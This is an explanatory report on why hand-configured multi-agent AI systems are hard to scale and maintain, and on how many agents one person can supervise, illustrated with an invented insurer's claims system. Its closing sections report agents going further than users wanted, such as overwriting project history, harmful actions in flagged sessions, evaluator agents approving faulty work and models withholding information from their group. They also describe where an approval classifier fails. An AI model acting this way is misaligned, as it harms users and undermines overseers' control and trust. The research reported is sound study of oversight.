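# Human oversight and manual configuration as limits on scaling AI agent systems, and agents that learn their own problem-solving strategies

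## What is an agent system, and what work do people do in it?

An AI agent system is software in which one or more language models carry out a task by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Companies and researchers use them to write code, browse the web, answer customers and analyse financial or medical information. Many systems are teams of agents with narrow roles, and people write the roles, instructions, tools and rules for passing work between agents by hand. People also watch the system while it runs and rewrite parts of it when a task or tool changes. As companies run more agents, this human work can limit what the systems get done. One proposed remedy is to build agents that revise themselves from their own experience, though how much human work this would save depends on the kind of work.

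### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and stays unchanged. The next call therefore starts with no record of earlier ones. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier question only because the software around the model copies the earlier exchange into each new prompt.

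An *agent* is a language model run in a loop where it chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out and receives the result. Tools let it do things, such as looking up a policy, that a model alone could only write about. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides each turn of the loop into three steps. The model reads the history h and selects an action, α = π(h). The environment E returns an observation, o = E(α). The software then appends both to the history, which the model reads on the next turn. In the paper's example, the action is a search for "pandas" and the observation is that the search found five files. The next action might be to open one of them.

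The *harness* is the software that runs this loop. It consists of the instructions, tools, memory, control loop and permissions around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of the coding product Claude Code, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when checks run and when the work may stop.

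*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and illustrates them with a web research agent. The agent has tools to search, open pages, extract text from PDFs and write notes. It has standing instructions to prefer primary sources. A sandbox, a technical boundary around what the agent's programs can reach, confines it to certain websites and one project folder. Permission rules determine which actions go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which are prohibited. The agent may search and read freely, but it must ask before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file.

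An instruction is text that the model reads and usually follows, while a permission rule operates outside the model and blocks a forbidden action regardless of what the model outputs.

Because so much of an agent system is in its harness, the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Gertler and colleagues cite results from SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks for mobile apps, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in the harness Cursor. That comparison covered only 50 tasks and did not control for computing effort, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. An older result also shows a difference between harnesses. On hard tasks from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness built for the purpose and 6.7% in a general one.

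*Memory* is the part of the harness that gives the model information it would otherwise start without. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task and is lost when the task ends, from long-term memory, which remains afterward. *Experience Rot* (2026), an experimental paper on how agents use what they have kept, compares experience left in the running conversation with three other forms of long-term memory. The first is a memory file that the agent writes after a task and reads at the start of the next session. The second is a store from which the harness fetches only the entries that best match the new request. The third is a *skill*, a stored procedure in text or code that the agent can reuse on later tasks. In that experiment, the skill was a Python script that the agent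 had written and run itself.

### Specialist agents and an invented insurer

An *agent system* is one or more agents together with their tools, their memory and their rules for sharing work. The usual reason for building a team of agents, given by Fang and colleagues, is that a single agent often struggles to specialise and to coordinate the parts of a complex task. A *specialist agent* has a narrow role set by its own instructions, tools or training. An *orchestrator*, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task among the specialists and collects their results. In Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, a lead agent analyses the request, devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Kim and colleagues also study teams whose members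 exchange messages directly, teams whose members never communicate, and mixed arrangements.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that sub-agents are useful in long tasks mainly because they keep detail out of the orchestrator's working memory, where every token competes for the orchestrator's attention. Garg considers this more important than speed, the usual argument for sub-agents, but bases the claim on a single incident and calls the work exploratory. The drawback of this separation is that agents receive each other's findings only as compressed messages. Teams of agents can also be expensive to run. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a model working as a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game, while the same model in a fuller harness with several agents took six hours and $200 to produce a working one.

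A hypothetical home insurer has a claims system made up of an orchestrator and five specialist agents. The intake agent reads the customer's report and asks for any missing information. The policy lookup agent finds the policy and returns its coverage and deductible (the part of the loss the customer bears). The damage assessment agent estimates the repair cost from photographs and invoices. The payment agent calculates and sends the payment, and the letters agent writes to the customer. The orchestrator passes each claim between the agents and combines their results. Payments up to $5,000 go out automatically, and larger ones wait for approval from a human claims handler.

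### Designing, supervising, reconfiguring

On 1 June the insurer introduces a new policy form. For water damage from that date on, the deductible rises from $500 to $1,000, and the policy no longer covers leaks lasting more than two weeks. The old form still governs earlier damage, and claims for it will keep arriving for months.

People have three jobs in this system, though those who talk about keeping "a human in the loop" tend not to distinguish them. *Designing* the system means deciding what the agents are and how they share the work. The insurer's engineers did most of this before launch, when they settled on five specialists and made policy lookup the source of the deductible. Because of the new form, the system must now also establish how long a leak lasted, so the engineers have to decide whether the intake agent should ask the customer or the damage assessment agent should judge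 from the photographs.

*Supervising*, usually called human oversight, means monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping what the system does while it runs. On 2 June, a claims handler opens a request to approve $7,500 for a pipe that burst the day before and did $8,000 of damage. The system has subtracted the old $500 deductible instead of the new $1,000 one. She changes the amount to $7,000, corrects the letter and approves both. Her correction applies only to that claim. That morning's smaller water claims fall below the approval limit, so the system overpays each by $500 without her seeing it.

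*Reconfiguring* stops the error from coming back. An engineer rewrites the instructions of the policy lookup agent so that it picks the form by the date of the damage. The engineer also gives the intake agent a new question, the damage assessment agent a new category for slow leaks, and the letters agent a paragraph explaining a refusal. The payment agent can stay as it is if it was designed to take the deductible from policy lookup. If an engineer instead typed "$500" into its instructions, someone has to remember that and find it.

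Designing and reconfiguring make up *manual configuration*, the human work of writing and revising roles, instructions, tools and workflows. The two happen at different times. The handler's supervising work grows with the number of claims, while the engineer's configuration work grows with the number of changes. Fang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most agent systems relied on hand-made configurations that stayed the same once in use, and they too gave the example of a customer service agent faced with new company policies.

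### What counts as a self-updating agent

A *self-updating agent* makes lasting changes to itself from its own experience. Most papers say "self-evolving" or "self-improving", but "self-updating" doesn't imply that the change was for the better. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent operationally as one that modifies its internal parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own past runs or feedback, with the explicit aim of performing better in future. In the survey's notation, an agent system Π completes a run τ and receives feedback r. An updating strategy f then turns it into a new system, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, which takes on the next task. Π′ does not have to perform better than Π to meet this definition.

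Gao and colleagues add three conditions. The change must come from the agent's experience and address its own weaknesses. It must persist and alter how the agent acts. The agent must also have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative, beyond learning from data that people give it. The insurer's policy lookup agent would meet the first two conditions if it received the handler's correction, wrote itself a rule about the new deductible and applied the rule to every later claim. It would meet the third if it also checked the week's payments for the same mistake. Gao and colleagues apply the conditions loosely because they regard full autonomy as an aspiration and want to cover the early steps towards it.

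A *fixed agent* can appear to adapt during a task. If someone tells it the new deductible in the middle of a claim, it will use the right figure for the rest of that claim because the correction is now in its history. But it will use the old deductible on the next water claim. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes temporary state, such as this history, which the system typically discards when the task ends, from the agent's lasting configuration, and counts only changes to the configuration as self-improvement.

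An agent that stores past conversations is harder to classify. Its memory may hold what *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls factual memory: past events, details about the user and the state of the surroundings. The insurer's letters agent might recall that a customer prefers email without getting any better at writing letters. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) contrasts this kind of memory with experiential memory, which keeps attempts, failures and strategies so that the agent solves later tasks better. The distinction is not always clear, and Gao and colleagues count Mem0, a system that extracts facts from dialogue and keeps them current, among their representative methods. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, consider how the stored material is used. Their core scope includes an agent that writes or revises material that later steers its actions,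 but not a system that only retrieves from an unchanging collection of documents. By that test, a saved conversation is only storage until the agent retrieves the handler's remark from it and acts on that remark in someone else's claim.

A *design search* happens before people release the system. Software generates many candidate agent systems, tries them on test tasks and keeps the best. The survey by Gao and colleagues includes two such methods: ADAS, which searches through agent designs written as code, and AFlow, which combines ready-made building blocks. The search does some of the design work, but if it ends before release, the agent it produces is fixed and people still have to do all the reconfiguring. On 2 June the winning design would subtract $500, just as a hand-made one would. An *online update*, by contrast, is a lasting change that the agent makes while the system is in use,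 by learning from the results of its own work.

### The parts that can change

Gao and colleagues sort the changeable parts of an agent system into model, context, tools and architecture. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same division and write the agent as a tuple of model weights (Θ), memory (M), tools and skills (T), and workflow (W). At the insurer, changes to these parts could look like this.

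| Part | What it consists of | A change the claims system might make |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets | The damage assessment model trains further on the system's own settled claims |
| Memory | Stored notes and records, with the instructions that the model reads | Policy lookup saves a rule: for water damage from 1 June, use the new deductible |
| Skills and tools | Stored procedures, and programs that the agent can call | Intake writes a script that works out a leak's duration from the plumber's invoice |
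| Workflow | The order of steps and the division of work among agents | The orchestrator sends every water claim back to intake for a start date before assessment |

The rows differ in how much a change affects. New weights affect everything the model does, and Ren and colleagues describe this route as slow and costly but stable. Changes to the harness are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse. A skill can belong to more than one row, because an agent can store the same procedure as a program, as a paragraph of instructions or, after training, in the weights. An engineer can read the program or the instructions and delete a line.

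Anyone who lets a system change itself needs a way to block bad changes and deal with any that get through. *Validation* means testing a proposed update before it can affect real work. An *audit* is a later review of what a system did, what changed in it, and who or what allowed the change. *Rollback* restores an earlier version of the system, but it does not undo actions taken in the meantime, such as sending payments or letters.

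## Why do hand-designed teams of specialist agents become hard to maintain?

The insurer's new policy form changed one deductible and excluded one kind of leak, but the engineer had to revise four of the six agents and check a fifth. In a team of specialists, knowledge of the business is spread across several sets of instructions, and somebody has to keep them consistent. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *EvoAgent* that relying on human-designed frameworks limits what agent systems can do and how far they can grow. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) adds that experts must manually intervene whenever a team needs a new role or a different structure. Both papers propose another way of building a team, so they have reason to stress the drawbacks of the usual one.

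### How the work grows

A rough formula for the configuration work is:

monthly hours = changes per month × agents that each change touches × hours to revise and retest one agent

Suppose the insurer makes five changes a month, each change affects four agents, as the June form did, and each agent takes three hours to update. The engineer then spends 60 hours a month on configuration. These figures, like all the insurer's figures here, are invented. Suppose the insurer then adds car insurance, with six more specialists under the same orchestrator, for a total of twelve agents. Car insurance has its own forms, prices and tools, so the number of changes doubles.

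| Invented case | Changes per month | Agents touched | Hours per agent | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Twelve agents, each change stays within one kind of insurance | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| Twelve agents, some changes affect both kinds | 10 | 6 | 3 | 180 |
| As above, with longer retests | 10 | 6 | 4 | 240 |

Under the formula, the work can grow at the same rate as the team, as in the second row, where both double. It grows faster only if a larger team also means that each change affects more agents, or that each agent takes longer to retest because its errors can disrupt more of the agents it works with. In the last row, twice as many agents need four times the hours. A full-time engineer works about 160 hours a month, so the insurer would have to hire a second one.

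One reason to expect such growth is that the number of possible links between agents rises faster than the number of agents. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six agents have up to 15 links and twelve have up to 66. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) use this count in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* but warn that it describes potential links, not the messages agents actually send. If the agents connect only through a central coordinator, each new agent adds only one link. The insurer's orchestrator has five links to its specialists and would have eleven after the expansion.

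In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe the effort of maintaining a system as roughly proportional to m + αn. Here m is the number of role prompts (the instructions that define each agent's job), n is the number of handoff protocols (the rules for what each agent passes on, reads and ignores), and α is the effort of maintaining a handoff relative to a prompt. If the two take equal effort (α = 1), the insurer's expansion from 6 prompts and 5 handoffs to 12 prompts and 11 handoffs raises the total from 11 units to 23. If every pair of agents had its own handoff, the total would rise from 21 units to 78.

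An orchestrator does not remove every dependency, though. The insurer's letters agent never exchanges messages with the damage assessment agent, but its paragraph on refusals works only if the damage assessment agent labels slow leaks with a specific category. If an engineer renames that category, the paragraph stops working, and a diagram of the links between agents would not show this dependency.

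Evidence on how much of this work real teams do is limited. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) classified the commits (saved code changes) of open-source multi-agent projects. Adaptive changes, which keep software working when its environment changes, made up 24.3% of commits. Another 27.4% corrected faults, and 40.8% were improvements, mostly new features. Coordination among agents accounted for 10% of reported issues, compared with 22% for bugs and 14% for infrastructure. Adapting to change is therefore a substantial part of the work but not most of it, although commit counts are only a rough measure of effort because a commit can take a minute or a week.

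How long each revision takes depends partly on the software. According to *WeaveMX* (2026), changing a workflow in frameworks where developers define the team in code means writing connecting code, managing dependencies and arranging how the system saves its state. When only a prompt changes, the edit takes minutes and retesting takes most of the time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 70% of the agents relied on prompting off-the-shelf models and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Retesting most of these systems therefore takes people's time as well as computing time.

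### Anthropic's harness from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Models change, just as business rules do, and a new model can make a carefully built part of the harness pointless. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described this happening to a harness that builds complete web applications over several hours.

An early version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window (the text it can read at once) filled up. The engineers called this "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation did not fix it, so they built context resets, in which the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. The resets solved the problem but made the harness slower and more complicated, and they used more tokens.

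Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, and the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same resets as having become "dead weight".

The next version of the harness, which built the $200 computer game, ran on Opus 4.5 and had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and graded it. The generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on the criteria for finished work. One sprint of a test project had 27 criteria.

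The evaluator needed a lot of configuration. In early runs it found real faults but approved the work anyway. Agents are often this lenient when they grade an agent's work. The engineer went through several rounds of reading its logs, picking out judgements that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions before the grading was reasonable.

The finished harness was good but "bulky, slow, and expensive", so the engineer tried to remove whatever the model no longer needed. The first attempt cut it back radically and lost the original performance, and it was hard to tell which parts that performance had depended on. The engineer then removed one component at a time and checked the effect each time.

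This method is sensible, but it can mislead when two components do overlapping work. If either the planner's specification or the sprint agreement is enough to keep the generator on course, removing just one does no harm, so each looks useless. The loss would appear only if both were removed. An engineer has to test combinations to rule this out. The insurer's five specialists, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and eleven specialists allow 2,048.

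During this work, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the engineer removed the sprints. In a test project, a browser-based music production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator attempted less and built an application with fewer features. The evaluator checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint.

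Whether the evaluator was worth its cost depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, the test projects were close to the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could easily do many such tasks alone, and for those the evaluator only added cost. It still helped with the harder parts of the music program, where it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

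The account rests on one engineer's judgement of a few projects, all using Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting that its newer models need less help. Still, it shows why a model upgrade takes so much time under the formula above. An upgrade affects every agent, so at three hours each it takes 18 hours for the insurer's six agents and 36 for twelve, before anyone tests a combination. The engineer does not expect this work to disappear. The revision that removed the sprints also added instructions for building AI features into the applications, and the engineer concludes that the range of useful harness designs shifts as models improve but does not shrink.

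### Faults that begin in the specification

The context resets suited the model they were designed for, but other faults are present from the start. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces. About 44% of the failures fall under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents and 24% under verification.

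At the insurer, an orchestrator with no rule for when a claim is finished would be a system design fault. An intake agent failing to ask for a missing date would fall under misalignment, and paying a claim without checking the deductible would fall under verification.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives different percentages (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), which come from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. The largest category in that version was called "specification issues", but the data do not show that badly written instructions cause more than 40% of failures, because the category includes agents that repeat steps or lose the conversation history. In the latest version, only 13.3% of failures consist of an agent disobeying its task or role specification, and some of those agents may have had clear instructions.

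When Cemri and colleagues improved the role specifications, results rose by 9.4%. This is more direct evidence that specifications matter, though the gain, while worthwhile, falls far short of solving the problem. Most of the models in the study were from GPT-4o's generation, so the exact shares may not hold for current ones.

MAST also covers only teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that hold private information and act for different parties, as the insurer's damage assessment agent would if it negotiated with a builder's agent. These agents can fail in new ways, such as when one never discovers what another can do, although some MAST failures, such as losing shared conversation history, cannot occur. Connecting the claims system to outside agents would therefore give the engineers more kinds of failure to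 check for, even if their own six agents stayed the same.

### What coordination costs

Even if the insurer could hire as many engineers as it liked and every instruction were correct, the team might do worse than a single agent, because its members have to divide the task and pass information to one another.

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of how agents are organized by testing 260 configurations. These combined models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, a team under an orchestrator, a team whose members message each other, and a hybrid of the last two. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a team could not do better simply by using more computation.

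Teams performed between 80.8% better and 70.0% worse than a single agent. The 80.8% gain was on Finance-Agent, which tests agents on the work of an entry-level analyst. Single agents succeeded on 34.9% of tasks, and teams under an orchestrator succeeded on 63.1%. The work is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings.

On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% for single agents to 17.0% for teams of independent agents. It fell by at least 39% for every other kind of team. In one example, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average effect of using a team was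 −0.3%.

In insurance claims work, policy lookup and damage assessment can happen at the same time, but payment has to wait for both.

The most reliable predictor of whether adding agents would help was how well a single agent already did. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding more tended to bring no benefit or to do harm. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study, Kim and colleagues call this threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule was correct in 94% of the validation cases, which came from two of the six benchmarks. There were exceptions elsewhere. On WorkBench, a test of common office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, but teams whose members messaged each other did 5.6% better.

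Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the execution traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. The difference in failed tasks is small. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification on its own also had no statistically significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination. An orchestrator may plausibly catch errors before they spread, but the 17.2 figure is a poor measure of that benefit.

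Kim and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model that picked the best of five arrangements in 87% of held-out configurations. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a rule based only on the language model's capability was right 54% of the time. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), since predicting the score is harder than ranking five arrangements on a familiar kind of task. A much simpler version, using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little to a forecast of the score. Forecasts for an unfamiliar kind of task remain weak. The insurer could use the 45% rule to decide what to test first, but it would still have to run the test on its own claims.

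Larger teams also spend more of their effort communicating. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while a team under an orchestrator needed 27.7. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where T is the number of turns and n is the number of agents. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these figures are extrapolations from the averages of smaller teams. As the number of turns grows, a fixed budget leaves each agent less for its own reasoning.

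Wu and colleagues varied the team from 1 to 32 agents on software tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising, so eight is not a general recommendation. They also compared their own team of specialists under a coordinator with the coding agent Claude Code on five tasks. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and took 214.5 seconds on average, while Claude Code completed 82.0% and averaged 159.7 seconds. It would be hard to justify maintaining several sets of instructions for such a small gain on so few tasks.

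### Why automatic design does not remove this cost

A shortage of engineers and a loss of information between agents need different remedies. Software that designs agent teams can ease the shortage, and *EvoMAS* (2026) cites several methods whose designs have outperformed hand-made ones. But an automatically designed team still has to divide its work among agents, so it can also lose information between them. Suppose such software revised the insurer's four agents overnight and saved the engineer twelve hours. If a customer then told the intake agent that a leak had lasted three weeks, and the orchestrator passed on only "kitchen leak", the insurer would still pay a claim that its policy excludes.

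Models also often fail to give each agent the right information. Sun and colleagues tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information, including one that no role needed. The model had to give every role exactly the pieces it needed, sometimes by listing them and sometimes by writing the full prompts. A single missing or extra piece counted as a failure. The models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. On average, an answer sent about two pieces to roles that didn't need them.

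This standard is severe, because a superfluous sentence in a prompt is often harmless. Sun and colleagues also scored only the prompts, not the work of agents that used them. Later models may do better, although GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.7%, well below the earlier GPT-5.5.

Teams that organize themselves have had similar trouble in operation. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used the MAST categories to examine such teams and found "illusory coordination", where good results hide poor cooperation among the agents. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents working together performed worse than one.

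Better models will not necessarily solve this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that were told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that weren't competent enough to cooperate. The experiment used older models, but it distinguishes two causes of poor cooperation that need different fixes, and an automatic designer that only rewrote role descriptions might not address either.

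### Fewer specialists and stable interfaces

If both burdens grow with the number of agents, an obvious remedy is to use fewer. Sun and colleagues recommend a small set of roles with stable responsibilities. Maintaining a role's prompt is worth the work if the role runs thousands of times, but not if it runs twice a month.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to ask what they can stop doing. It recommends general tools, such as a command line and a text editor, over structures built for one task. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter its tool results, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Better models also scored higher without any redesign of the setup. With the same method of summarising earlier work, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on that test, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%.

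Specialists can also be temporary. In general-purpose harnesses such as Claude Code, an agent can start sub-agents when a task needs them, so there are fewer permanent roles to maintain. Anthropic reports that this ability raised Opus 4.6's BrowseComp result by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs, a small gain compared with those from filtering and better models.

Stable interfaces instead limit how far a change spreads. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents separates the session (a log of everything that happened), the harness and the sandbox where programs run. The harness calls a sandbox or tool by sending a name and an input, and receives text in return. Developers can then replace the sandbox or tool without rewriting the rest, much as a program can read a file the same way from different kinds of disk. In the formula, a good interface reduces the number of agents that a change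 affects. Anthropic designed these interfaces to outlast any particular harness, including its current ones.

The insurer could replace its five specialists with one general agent. The policy forms would sit in a folder, and payments would go through a dedicated tool that still required a claims handler's approval above $5,000. For the June change, the engineer would add the new form to the folder and write the rule on slow leaks once. Each change would touch one agent instead of four. Retesting that agent would take longer because it does everything, perhaps six hours instead of three. Five changes a month would then take 5 × 1 × 6 = 30 hours, half the original 60, without any self-updating. But the agent that reads customers' messages could also request payments, so the limits built into the payment tool would matter more.

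Anthropic sells both the models and the hosted service, and its evidence comes mostly from coding and web research. Even so, this alternative is the standard a self-updating system has to beat. Comparing the system only with an elaborate hand-made team could overstate its benefits, because part of the saving might come from dropping unnecessary specialists.

A stronger model makes some configuration unnecessary, such as the context resets, which made up for a weakness in the earlier model. But it cannot infer that the deductible rose to $1,000 on 1 June. Somebody has to supply that fact and decide how the system should determine how long a leak has lasted. With one agent and one folder of forms, the engineer makes each update in one place, but still has to know that something has changed.

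## How many agents can one person supervise, and how well?

Fewer specialists and stable interfaces would save the insurer's engineer time, but they would barely help the claims handler, who approves every payment above $5,000. If the number of claims doubles, so does the number of requests she has to read. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft prototype for working alongside agents, argues that starting many agents is trivial and that the main limit is people's ability to oversee them. Robotics researchers ran into the same limit two decades earlier and wrote a formula for it.

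### The fan-out formula

*Fan-out* is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced the measure in 2003. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on the robot before leaving it again. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula, which simplifies to a ratio plus one:

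fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes unattended and then needs four minutes of attention. While it works, its supervisor has time to attend to 20 / 4 = 5 other agents, which makes six in all. But people also need time to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes at every switch, each visit lasts six minutes, and fan-out falls to 20 / 6 + 1 = 4.3, or about four agents.

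Switching time also affects which improvements are worth making. If switching took no time, doubling the unattended time or halving the attention time would raise fan-out from 6 to 11. When the supervisor needs two minutes to catch up after each switch, doubling the unattended time raises fan-out from 4.3 to 7.7, but halving the attention time raises it only to 6, because the catch-up time stays the same.

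These numbers are upper limits. A supervisor at full fan-out is busy every minute, so if one agent has a problem that takes 15 minutes, the others finish and wait. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. The formula also assumes that the robots work independently, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their work on robot teams. The insurer's agents rely on each other's results. If the policy lookup agent returns the wrong deductible while the handler is busy elsewhere, the payment agent will use it before she gets back.

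The measured number of robots one person can supervise varies with the task. *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* had people direct simulated robots in a search task and found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight.

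Olsen and Wood also distinguish the time a robot can keep working from the time a person can safely ignore it. The available data on software agents mostly cover how long they keep working. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's early 2026 study of millions of interactions with its models. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Newer models can run for hours, but a long run does not show that ignoring the agent was safe.

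In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking on them as needed. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing it piece by piece. This is one person's account in a promotional article, though the number is close to the 4.3 in the example above.

### What people catch

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can attend to, not how well the person notices the agents' mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, which for most of its history asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the constant clicking led to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in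 Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do object to some proposals, although people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Clearer evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

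Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

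The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Its data from real use favour auto mode too, but they are weaker evidence because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

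The classifier did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

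Before auto mode became the default, many users had already stopped reviewing commands. About 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In the earlier study of autonomy, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, so experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste, according to the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

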